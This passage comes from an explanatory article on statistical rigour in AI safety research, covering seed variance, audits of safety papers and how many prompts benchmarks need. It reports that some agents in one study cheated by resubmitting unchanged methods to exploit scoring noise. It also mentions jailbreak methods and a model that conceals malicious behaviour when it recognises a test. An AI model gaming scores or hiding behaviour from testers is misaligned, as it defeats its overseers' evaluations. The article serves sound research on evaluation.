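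They also found that repeating only part of the work has limited value. Researchers usually tune a method's settings once and then retrain with several seeds, so all the runs share the same tuning, and a lucky choice there lifts them all. If $v$ is the variance of a single run and $\rho$ the correlation between runs, the variance of an average over $k$ runs is

$$\frac{v}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,v$$

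The second term does not disappear as $k$ grows. With $\rho = 0.5$, for example, 100 runs are about as precise as two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues measured something close to this when they varied only the starting weights. Even on the task where that worked best, 100 retrainings were about as precise as two full repetitions that included the tuning. Varying everything except the tuning worked much better. It matched the precision of between 2 and 100 full repetitions, depending on the task, and took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 for 100 full repetitions.

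*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) classes two habits in language research as risky: fixing one seed so that others can replicate the result, and varying only the seed to compare methods. More than half of the 85 papers it sampled did at least one. A fixed seed helps others reproduce a result, but the method might have done worse with a different seed.

Researchers can also vary the data through cross-validation, in which they repeatedly split a dataset into training and test parts and train and test the method on each split. The standard approximation suggests that the benefit of adding splits runs out quickly. If each split holds back 20% of the data for testing, then under this approximation no number of splits can do more than a single test set five times as large. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) found larger gains. In its experiments on medical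 images and on fine-tuning language models, 20 splits were worth up to about 11 times as much test data. Its measure covers only the noise from a limited test set, not real differences in quality between the trained models.

Using twenty splits also means training twenty times, and many researchers don't do this even in fields where datasets are small and models take little compute to train. Eve and colleagues cite an analysis of 10,963 studies of machine learning in healthcare, which reportedly found that fewer than 14% used cross-validation.

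### Language models add noise of their own

With language models, part of the apparent difference between two training runs can come from randomness in the evaluation. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports scores for nine models under 20 seeds, without retraining. The seeds changed only the random sampling of the models' answers. Scores varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME'24, which has 30 competition maths problems, and by up to 13 on AMC'23, which has 40.

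The paper calls these figures standard deviations in one place, but the largest can't be one. If a model answers 30 problems independently, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed 9.1 points. A gap of 15 points between the best and worst of 20 seeds is possible and would suggest a standard deviation of about 4. One fixed model in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) scored between 42.9 and 47.5 on AIME 2024 across three seeds, even with eight answers to each problem.

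Noise from the randomness in a model's answers takes much less compute to reduce than variation from training. Suppose the scores of retrained models have a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds, with 3 points from training and 4 from the answers. (Variances add, so 9 + 16 = 25, the square of 5.) Collecting 16 answers per problem instead of one would cut the 4 points to 1 and the total standard deviation to about 3.2. Detecting a 5-point improvement would then take about 8 training runs per recipe instead of 17. Researchers can make this reduction only if someone has measured the two kinds of variation separately.

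### Safety scores after repeated fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how repeatable this effect is. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on each of two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with the safety-related questions removed. They used five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data, which gave 100 model versions. A side experiment with different training answers added 50. Each version responded to the 440 harmful requests of SORRY-Bench, and an automatic judge measured the share that the model fulfilled.

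Harmfulness rose substantially over the original model in every combination of model and dataset, so the main finding held when the seed changed. The size of the rise was less stable. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

A range of 9 points over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. This probably overestimates the typical spread, since Fraser and colleagues singled out their most extreme case. Some of the spread also comes from randomness in the answers rather than from training, but with 440 prompts, that randomness can contribute a standard deviation of at most about 2 points. Differences between prompts contribute nothing, because all five versions were tested on the same ones.

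With a spread of 4 points across seeds, a researcher would need about four runs with a defence and four without to show that it cuts harmfulness by 10 points. Showing a 5-point cut would take about a dozen of each. A researcher who fine-tunes once with the defence and once without could easily report a 5-point gain that comes from the seeds. Fraser and colleagues found that Llama's average harmfulness was higher when the models answered with more randomness, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with a single fine-tuned model might have concluded the opposite.

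Earlier studies of fine-tuning disagreed on whether harmfulness falls or rises with more passes through the data. In these experiments it rose or stayed level. The earlier studies used different models and settings, so seeds may not explain the disagreement, but Fraser and colleagues note that most experiments of this kind are run only once, which makes that explanation hard to rule out. Their own study used only one benchmark and two models that are tiny by current standards, and it can't show whether larger models vary more or less between runs.

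### When nobody can afford a second run

An obvious objection is that this advice suits only small models, since nobody is going to train a leading language model 17 times to satisfy a power calculation. Fraser and colleagues accept that cost is a serious constraint, and they also point to the environmental impact. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cost them $37.95 per run on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, so they repeated it with several seeds only on Alpaca.

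The objection is weak for the many safety papers that study what happens after the expensive training is finished, such as whether a fine-tuning method removes refusals or strengthens them. Five Alpaca runs would have cost under $90. Repeating only the fine-tuning leaves out variation from the original training, but that variation doesn't matter for a claim about how to fine-tune one particular model.

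The objection is correct for the largest training runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that "A single lucky seed is not evidence". That is true for a claim that one method is slightly better than another, but a single run can support other claims.

A single training run can support a claim about the finished model, as in Dietterich's example of the blood-cell classifier. A developer testing a model before release doesn't need to know how other runs of the same training procedure would have turned out.

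A single run can also show that something is possible. One model that deceives its testers proves that its training method can produce such models. But if the model from one run behaves well, the method might still produce a dangerous model on the next run. Even five clean runs out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 52%, by the exact binomial method.

A large difference between two single runs may be credible if researchers can estimate the spread from a smaller model or a similar experiment. If runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 7, so a gap of more than 14 points would be significant. This relies on the estimated spread being right, so the paper should state its source.

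Finally, an author with a fixed budget can run an experiment once on each of several models. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh single results for five models against five runs of one model. Which is better depends on the claim. One run per model can't show that a defence works better on one model than on another. But if a defence did nothing, all five results would go in the same direction about 6% of the time. A defence that lowered harmfulness on all five models would therefore just miss the usual 5% threshold, but the results would give some evidence that it helps across models of that kind, which five runs of one model could not provide.

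## What do AI safety papers report?

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI safety papers train with several seeds, give error bars or run significance tests. The closest attempts are two small audits in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026). They cover alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to keep AI systems' goals and behaviour compatible with human values. Navaie argues that alignment research needs stricter standards of evidence than the rest of the field because it has to show that certain failures will not happen, which a good average score can't do. Navaie also proposes a code of eight principles for alignment papers and uses the audits to support it.

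### A pilot of ten papers

Navaie registered a plan in advance to draw a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers and have two people code each one. So far he has published a pilot of ten papers, which he coded alone. Four are about learning from human feedback, where people's judgements of a model's answers steer its training. Three are about safety evaluation and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Two try to explain what happens inside a model, and one is about robustness. He gave each paper a yes or no on five markers:

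| Marker | Papers with a yes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0% to 27.8% |
| Stated residual risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 59.6% to 98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8% to 40.4% |

He used Wilson intervals, which, unlike the usual formula, have a sensible width even when the count is 0 out of 10. A Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. If 27.8% of all alignment papers had independent verification, the standard error for a sample of ten would be 14.2 percentage points, and an observed rate of 0% would be 1.96 standard errors below the true rate. For any higher true rate, 0% would be more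 than 1.96 standard errors away, so the interval's upper limit is 27.8%.

Navaie regards the zero as his most informative result and concludes from the interval's upper limit that independent verification "cannot be common in alignment research". The interval is too weak a basis for this, because it accounts only for chance in which ten papers were sampled, and not for mistakes by the single coder, who was arguing that the field verifies too little. The marker is also very hard to earn. A paper gets a yes if it reports that outsiders have already repeated, audited or attacked the work behind its main claim. Other teams can usually replicate a result only after it is published, so nearly every new paper in any field would get a no. Navaie has no mainstream papers for comparison.

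The 40% for worst-case results mostly reflects the mix of papers he chose. All four papers on red-teaming and robustness report worst-case results, and none of the other six do. If seven of the ten papers had been on red-teaming and robustness, the same pattern would have given 70%. The Wilson interval doesn't account for this choice because it assumes the ten papers are random draws from a single pool.

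Only the 90% figure for residual risk or uncertainty sounds like evidence about statistical reporting. A paper qualifies for this marker if its limitations section goes beyond boilerplate, which Navaie calls "a deliberately low bar". A paper with single runs and no error bars would qualify if it included a thoughtful paragraph on what had not been tested, but a confidence interval around every number would not be enough without such a paragraph. As Navaie describes them, none of the five markers covers seeds, error bars or significance tests.

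### Eight papers on a scoring rubric

For the second audit, Navaie scored eight influential papers from 2017 to 2023 on each of his eight principles. A paper got 0 if the practice was absent, 1 if it was partly there and 2 if the paper met the standard. He chose the papers for breadth and says that they don't represent the field. The averages for four of the principles were:

| Principle | Human feedback (4 papers) | Red-teaming and evaluation (2) | Interpretability (1) | Robustness (1) |
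|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in proportion to the evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Independent verification | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial testing | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Uncertainty accounting | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

By one of Navaie's measures, 90% of alignment papers deal with uncertainty, but all eight papers scored zero on his other measure, uncertainty accounting. He finds the two results consistent, because authors admit limitations in prose but rarely go further. To score 2, a paper needs a structured list of its assumptions, known unknowns and failure modes, a statement of the remaining risk with the evidence that would refute it, and calibration or sensitivity analyses where they apply. A paper without such a list could not score 2, however good its error bars were.

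Error bars would fit most naturally under the principle that claims should be in proportion to the evidence. Navaie first words this principle as a requirement that authors match the strength of a claim to "effect sizes, credible intervals, or formal proofs" (a credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval), but the scoring instructions omit that requirement. Full marks require clear metrics and baselines, enough experimental detail, and at least one check of robustness, so a paper with one training run and no intervals could still get them. The criteria for the other principles don't mention seeds, error bars or statistical tests either.

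Navaie's summary is also harsher than the scores. He writes that independent verification and uncertainty accounting "score near zero across all groups audited". That is true of uncertainty accounting, but independent verification averages 0.63 out of 2 over the eight papers, and the interpretability and robustness papers each got a 1. Under the instructions, a paper gets a 1 for strong internal checks without outside replication, so he may mean that no paper met the full standard.

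To check the scoring, a second person independently scored three of the eight papers. The two coders gave the same score in 20 of 24 cases (83%). Weighted kappa was 0.79, where 0 means that coders agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 means that they always agree. It treats a score of 0 against a 2 as a worse disagreement than a 0 against a 1. A Wilson interval for the share of agreement would run from 64% to 93% even if the 24 scores were independent, which they aren't, because they come from only three papers. Navaie gives the same warning and claims only that the rubric is usable.

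The audit also shows that the two literatures overlap. Four of the eight papers appeared at NeurIPS or ICLR, the conferences that the audits of mainstream papers sampled. One of those four, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, is about writing better summaries, so it counts as a mainstream paper by the definition used here.

### Do mainstream papers "routinely" report intervals?

Navaie doesn't count error bars, partly because he assumes papers report them. He writes that mainstream papers "routinely report confidence intervals or *p* values" but seldom deal with deeper kinds of uncertainty, such as wrong modelling assumptions or conditions that differ from those in the test.

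The first half of Navaie's sentence is wrong for most of the mainstream papers that anyone has surveyed. Király and colleagues found confidence intervals in 32% of the NeurIPS papers they examined, and Bajgar and colleagues found none in the papers they examined on two popular benchmarks. One of the works Navaie cites in support describes the NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility programme, where 49% of authors claimed on a checklist to have clearly defined error bars. "Routinely" is accurate for graph machine learning, where about 80% of papers give standard deviations for a good part of their results.

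The second half may well be right, and it matters more for safety. An interval computed from 150 harmful prompts doesn't account for an attacker who finds a style of request that nobody thought to include, or for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. But researchers who assume their field already reports ordinary error bars are unlikely to check whether it does. If safety papers inherited their reporting habits from mainstream machine learning, many of them lack both ordinary error bars and the kind of uncertainty estimate that Navaie wants to add.

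### Benchmarks and the 16% figure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger audit of papers that introduce benchmarks for language models, including some safety work. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, up to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model then screened the titles and abstracts, which left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers read those, kept 445 and answered a long list of questions about each.

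The most widely reported result was that only 16.0% of the benchmark papers, about 71, used proper statistics. Accounts differ on what these papers did. The Decoder, a technology news site, described them as applying statistical tests to compare models. Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* described them as including any measure of uncertainty or statistical testing. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), uses the phrase "statistical methods", which could mean either.

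Bean and colleagues describe their 16.0% figure inconsistently. In their results, it is the share that "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results", and in their recommendations, the share that "conducted any statistical testing". A paper that reports standard deviations but runs no test would count under the first description but not the second.

The first description is probably the accurate one. Reviewers had to name the statistical methods each paper used to aggregate and compare its results, and the examples they were given included "mean and variance", which is not a statistical test. Bean and colleagues also illustrate their advice with GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, and under statistical methods they credit the GSM8K paper with reporting several runs with standard deviations. If so, 84% of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty for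 their comparisons, and at most 16% ran a significance test.

Because Bean and colleagues tried to include every paper that met their criteria, the main doubt about the figure is whether the reviewers coded the papers correctly. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers. They agreed 95% of the time on whether a benchmark was publicly available, but only 54% of the time on whether its authors explicitly defined what it measured, and guessing on a yes-or-no question would produce 50% agreement. The published agreement scores leave out the question on statistics, so the level of agreement on it is unknown. Error bars often sit in appendices, where a reviewer with a long questionnaire can miss them. If the reviewers missed the error bars in a third of the papers that had them, the true share would be 24%.

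Bean and colleagues recommend reporting uncertainty for all main scores, but concede that confidence intervals may sometimes take too much computation. This justifies omitting an interval only if it requires repeated runs. Researchers can calculate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions using the answers they already have. About 81% of the benchmarks score at least some answers by exact matching, which marks each one right or wrong, so benchmark developers could use the simple formula that Miller recommends.

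However, Miller's formula assumes that questions are drawn at random, and only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random selection for any of their questions, with 7.0% using it for all of them. Most authors picked questions to fit a plan or a rule, or took whatever data was easy to get. The interval is still useful as a minimum test, because a difference that could be due to chance in a random draw is unlikely to hold up when the questions are chosen in another way.

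It is unclear how well the 16% figure applies to safety papers. Alignment benchmarks make up 8.1% of the total, about 36 papers, and Bean and colleagues don't give a separate figure for them. They have released their coded data, so someone else could calculate it, but the estimate would be imprecise. If six of the 36 papers used uncertainty estimates or tests, close to the overall rate, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 8% to 32%. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, a serious gap for safety because developers run many of the most important tests themselves.

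### The missing comparison

There appears to be no audit that checks both safety papers and mainstream papers for the same details about seeds, error bars and statistical tests. The closest audits are *Frontier Lag* (2026) and the one it cites as its model, by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. *Frontier Lag* examines how well papers that evaluate AI models' abilities in applied fields document the model version and the methods used to elicit those abilities. The Center for AI Safety's audit compares safety claims with the evidence for them. The two audits measure different things, so their results can't be compared directly.

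Navaie's full study won't settle the matter either, though it will be a clear improvement on the pilot. It will cover 30 papers, and if half of them had a given marker, the confidence interval would run from 33% to 67%. If 50% of safety papers gave confidence intervals, compared with the 32% of mainstream papers that Király and colleagues found, a study would need about 115 papers from each literature to detect the difference with 80% power. It would also need the same coders and questionnaire for both groups, since the audits of mainstream papers differ at least as much by method as by conference.

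Until someone does this, the direct evidence on safety papers consists of a few remarks by researchers in the area, such as Fraser and colleagues' observation that most fine-tuning experiments are run only once, and whatever readers can learn from individual papers. Two papers from 2026 illustrate how much depends on the claim a paper makes, but they aren't a representative sample.

### A paper that states its own bias

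Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents can do a kind of safety research without human help. The agents, which run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, invent training methods to fix ten failures in a small open model, such as deception, flattery of the user, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents work on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method gets about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and a separate program then scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks.

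Several claims in the paper need different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Main threat to it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' methods work on a benchmark they never saw | The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all 10 failures | Says little about the size of the gain |
| The methods largely preserve general ability | 95% confidence intervals on three capability tests | A real loss can hide inside wide intervals |
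| The agents' best methods beat human experts' ideas | Best of about 150 scored methods against the best of 30 human ideas spread over seven failures | Unequal numbers of attempts |
| Starting from a human idea doesn't help the agents | 30 runs with a human idea and 30 without | Too few runs to see a modest benefit |

The first claim is the best supported. If the methods did nothing, the chance of all ten comparisons favouring them would be 1 in 1,024. The ten results aren't fully independent, because the failures share five small models, but each failure had its own agents and benchmarks. The agents never saw the extra benchmark, so they could not tune their methods to it. Chen and colleagues then used scores on that benchmark to choose among the leading methods for two further tests, one on larger models and one in simulated conversations that try to provoke bad behaviour. They acknowledge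 that the benchmark could then no longer serve as a fair final test, and they treat the simulated conversations, which played no part in any choice, as the real test.

The comparison with human experts is much weaker, partly for reasons that Chen and colleagues give. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores and is therefore, in their words, "biased upwards". If 150 equally good methods were each scored once with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score would be about 13 points too high. The human side had about four ideas for each failure, and the researchers averaged each idea over three seeds, so the best of those averages would be only about 3 points too high. The agents would then lead by about 10 points even if their methods were no better. Real methods differ in quality, which reduces the effect, but seven wins out of seven is still less impressive than it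 looks.

The bar was also low for three of the seven failures, where no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. The scoring rule makes zeros common. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{closed fraction} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The overall result is the geometric mean of these fractions (the product of $k$ numbers, raised to the power $1/k$), so it is zero if the score on any benchmark does not improve. Dividing by the remaining room for improvement also magnifies noise. If the untrained model scores 0.5, an error of 0.02 in the new score becomes 0.04 in the closed fraction. If it scores 0.9, the same error becomes 0.2.

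Some of the agents tried to exploit this noise. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of their work sessions and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. One of the three main forms of cheating was resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. A human researcher who reruns a training job until the result looks good does the same thing, usually unmonitored. The agents also had to write up each method before they saw its result, and the system froze that text. This stops an agent from inventing a rationale afterwards, but the agent can still make many honest attempts and pick the one that scored highest by chance.

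For general ability, the researchers rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of three capability tests fell entirely below the original model's. This rule is lenient. Two intervals of equal width separate only when the scores differ by about 3.9 standard errors, whereas an ordinary significance test requires about 2.8. On a test of 500 questions that the original model answers 70% correctly, a method could lose nearly 8 points and still pass. With 100 questions, it could lose nearly 18. Smaller, noisier tests are therefore easier to pass, which is the wrong incentive for a check meant to show that nothing got worse. Medical researchers who want to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one set the largest acceptable loss in advance and require the interval to rule out a larger one.

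The claim that human ideas don't help has a similar weakness. With 30 runs in each group, a test would have 80% power only if the benefit were at least about 0.7 times the standard deviation between runs. It would miss a benefit of half a standard deviation about half the time. Such a result supports the view that human guidance makes no large difference, but Chen and colleagues go a little further, suggesting that current agents "might not need" guidance from experienced researchers.

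### Claims about the inside of a model

Some safety work doesn't produce a success rate. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small set of internal states that a language model can put into words, maintain and use for reasoning, while most of its processing happens outside them. The paper's main tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. The researchers built it by measuring how a small change at one stage of the computation affects the output, averaged over 1,000 prompts.

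The 1,000 prompts serve a different purpose from the 150 harmful prompts. The researchers used the 1,000 to build the lens, and their claims depend on what they then found with it. Instead of an interval around the lens, they give a sensitivity check. They varied the method, including the number of texts they averaged over, and report that their qualitative results held up. This is a sensible way to express uncertainty for a tool of this kind, but an audit that searched for "±" would miss it.

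The paper's claims need different amounts of evidence. One claim is that suppressing the states in which a model recognises that it is being tested can bring out malicious behaviour it otherwise conceals. A single well-documented case is enough to show that this can happen. Another is that the lens "regularly" picks up abstract concepts that appear in neither the input nor the output. This claim is about frequency, so it needs a count over prompts that the researchers did not select for being interesting. The title's claim is about language models in general, so the unit of analysis is the model, and testing more prompts cannot make up for testing too few models.

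It is debatable whether this is a safety paper, because its main claim is about the structure of language models and uncovering hidden misbehaviour is one use of the finding. Navaie's sampling plan counts research on the internals of models as alignment research, and two of his ten pilot papers were of that kind. An auditor who followed his plan would have to decide how to count papers whose central claim needs no error bar. Counting them as failures would make safety papers look careless, while marking them "not applicable", as 36% of NeurIPS authors did in 2019, would leave a smaller group that looks much better.

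## Are a few hundred prompts enough?

A few hundred prompts can show that one system is much safer than another if harmful answers are fairly common. They are too few to detect small differences, and when only about 1% of answers are harmful, they usually can't show that a new model is better than an old one. They can also give an upper bound on a single model's failure rate, but even if all 300 answers are harmless, that bound is still about 1%.

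Beyer and colleagues give 100 to 500 prompts as the usual size of a dataset, but papers often use only part of one. The critics list evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and the paper with 40 is by Xhonneux, one of the critics. Researchers take subsets to save computing, to concentrate on hard prompts or to drop bad ones, and they often don't document which prompts they kept. A later team that wants a fair comparison has to rerun every rival method on the same subset. Beyer and colleagues propose that each new dataset come with a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims.

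### Comparing two systems

In the defence experiment from the opening section, the undefended model gave 75 harmful answers on 150 prompts and the defended model gave 60 on another 150. The p-value was 0.08. Researchers usually give both models the same prompts, however, and Miller recommends using that fact. If $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ are the standard errors of the two rates, and $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts, the standard error of the gap is

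$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

With separate prompts, $r$ is zero and the standard error in the example is 5.7 points. If both models were tested on the same 150 prompts and $r$ were 0.5, the standard error would fall to 4.0 points and the p-value to about 0.01. The difference between 50% and 40% would then be significant. A reader who sees only the two rates can't do this calculation, so Miller asks authors to publish the correlation or the paired standard error.

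For answers that are simply harmful or harmless, the correlation reduces to a count of disagreements. A prompt that breaks both models, or neither, gives no information about which is safer. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a mainstream paper on answering questions about videos, uses this to calculate the smallest gap that a paired test will detect 80% of the time:

$$\text{smallest detectable gap} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

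Here $d$ is the share of the $n$ prompts on which the two models disagree. The table applies the formula to sample sizes used in safety papers and compares the results with those of a test on separate prompts. It assumes that the worse model gives harmful answers half the time.

| Prompts per model | Detectable gap, separate prompts | Detectable gap, same prompts, models disagree on 20% |
|---|---|---|
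| 40 | 29 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 19 points | 13 points |
| 159 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 11 points | 7 points |
| 400 (HarmBench) | 10 points | 6 points |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 9 points | 5 points |

Models may disagree on far more than 20% of prompts, partly because their answers are random. If the prompts' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that answers every prompt twice will disagree with itself on a third of them. Collecting several answers to each prompt reduces this noise, and Miller's formula for the required number of prompts takes it into account:

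$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

The $z$ values are again 1.96 and 0.84, and $\delta$ is the gap to detect. $\omega^2$ is the variance, across prompts, of the difference between the two models' long-run rates. $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances among each model's answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per prompt. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten cuts the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

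Miller gets 969 questions for a 3-point gap by setting $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ to zero, which is realistic only if the evaluator can read the probability of each answer from the model. With one sampled answer per question and the other assumptions from his examples, the same formula gives nearly 3,900. His advice that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions is therefore modest, and the usual safety dataset has far fewer.

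### A published comparison, recalculated

Beyer and colleagues tested how much this matters on a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues, which reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 gave fewer harmful answers than existing leading models and also refused fewer harmless requests, a combination called a Pareto improvement. Beyer and colleagues compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two public datasets, StrongREJECT for harmful requests and XSTest for harmless ones that sound dangerous. They estimated the counts by measuring pixels in a published chart.

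| Dataset | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (313 harmful prompts) | 274 | 247 | 0.004 |
| XSTest (250 harmless prompts) | 232 | 222 | 0.12 |

The arithmetic is right. The gap on harmful requests is significant if the automatic judge labelled both models' answers correctly, but the gap on harmless requests is not. The claim of a Pareto improvement depends on both gaps, so the public datasets alone don't establish it. Beyer and colleagues add that the paper's findings as a whole remain sound, because it also reports results on larger internal datasets.

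A claim with two parts is harder to prove than either part alone. If the true rates equaled the measured ones, both gaps would be statistically significant in only about 28% of new tests of the same size.

The recalculation treats the two models as if they had answered different prompts. On XSTest, o1 refused 18 harmless prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 28. If Claude also refused at least 13 of the 18 prompts that o1 refused, the difference would be significant in an exact paired test, with a p-value of about 0.04 or lower. If the refusals were unrelated, only about two would overlap, and the paired p-value would be about as high as the unpaired one. A chart of totals doesn't show how many refusals overlapped, but the researchers who ran the models could have checked this from the results they already had.

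### When harm is rare

Harmful answers are common in these examples, but leading models give few of them unless someone attacks them with a clever method. The number of prompts needed rises steeply when harmful answers are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, simulated a comparison between a model with a 1% harm rate and an improved model with a 0.5% rate. A significance test detected the improvement 22.6% of the time with the 520 prompts of AdvBench and 18.7% of the time with the 400 prompts of HarmBench. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,679 prompts per model.

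This is a single-author preprint from a security company's research laboratory, but its numbers agree closely with the usual formula, which also gives 3,679 prompts per model. The formula gives power of 24% and 21% for the two datasets, slightly above the simulated values because it is less accurate when counts are this small. On 520 prompts, the old model would give about five harmful answers and the new one two or three. Kaur's test looks for a change in one direction only. For the more common two-sided test, the requirement rises to 4,670 prompts per model and the power with AdvBench falls to about 15%.

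Using the same prompts for both models would reduce the number needed by at most two thirds. In the best case, every prompt that breaks the improved model also breaks the old one, so the models disagree on only 0.5% of prompts and a two-sided test needs about 1,600. Even then, 520 prompts would be too few. An exact paired test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach significance, and 520 prompts would produce between two and three on average. If the two models' failures are unrelated, using the same prompts does not reduce the number needed.

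A drop from 8% to 4% is far easier to detect. A one-sided test needs about 430 prompts per model to reach 80% power, and half of the eight test suites Kaur examined are large enough. AdvBench is one of them, and HarmBench falls just short. But the calculation uses only the number of items in each suite, and some suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest measures unnecessary refusals, for example, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety.

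### The case for small sets

Small sets can be enough for research on jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a model to break its own rules. *GuidedBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing these methods, justifies using 200 prompts because the gaps between methods usually exceed 10 points. It reports that, with 200 prompts, the 95% interval for a success rate averages 6.21 points wide and pairwise comparisons of methods have more than 90% power.

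Those figures can't hold for all methods. With 200 independent prompts and a success rate near 50%, a 95% interval is about 14 points wide. A width of 6 points would require rates near 5% or 95%, or scoring with partial marks, which vary less than yes-or-no scores. The power to detect a 10-point gap also depends on the two rates. If each method gets its own 200 prompts, the power is about 92% for telling 15% from 5%, but only about 52% for telling 50% from 40%. Giving both methods the same prompts would improve the second figure.

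Beyer and colleagues concede that a small prompt set can be enough to show a large effect. They give the example of a study that used 50 prompts to show that attacks adapted to each model succeed very often. If an attack succeeds on all 50 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 93% to 100%, so 50 prompts are enough to show that the defence has failed.

They also point to the compute required. Even PAIR, an automated attack that uses a second language model to rewrite the request and needs less compute than GCG, can take 60,000 passes through a model for every prompt. This is a good reason to use fewer prompts when testing strong attacks. It doesn't apply to tests that send each prompt once and check the answer, such as tests for unnecessary refusals, which Beyer and colleagues consider feasible at large sizes even for academic groups.

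### Putting a ceiling on one model's failure rate

A developer may only want to show that one model rarely fails. The ideal result is no harmful answers at all, and the calculation for that case is short. If a model gives a harmful answer to a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that it gives none on $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

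$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a medical paper from 1983. No harmful answers on 520 prompts gives a limit of 0.57%, or one in 174. The limit is one-sided because, after a clean result, the only open question is how high the true rate might be. The two-sided 95% interval used earlier, which allowed a rate of up to 2.4% after 0 harmful answers out of 150, uses 3.7 instead of 3. With one harmful answer, the one-sided figure rises to about 4.7, so the limit for 520 prompts becomes 0.9%.

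A limit of 0.57% still allows about 5,700 harmful answers in a million similar requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports many cases where a model that looks safe gives harmful outputs too rarely for a normal test to detect, but often enough that they would occur in large-scale use.

Kaur also calculates how often a model with a known failure rate would pass a test without a single harmful answer. The middle columns of the table use the sizes of StrongREJECT and AdvBench.

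| True harm rate | Chance of passing 313 prompts | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Prompts needed to keep that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73% | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 95% | 29,956 |

A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts therefore passes a 313-prompt test 73% of the time. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification. The probability that a model which passed is unsafe is different, because it also depends on how many of the models developers test are unsafe, which can't be learned from a clean result.

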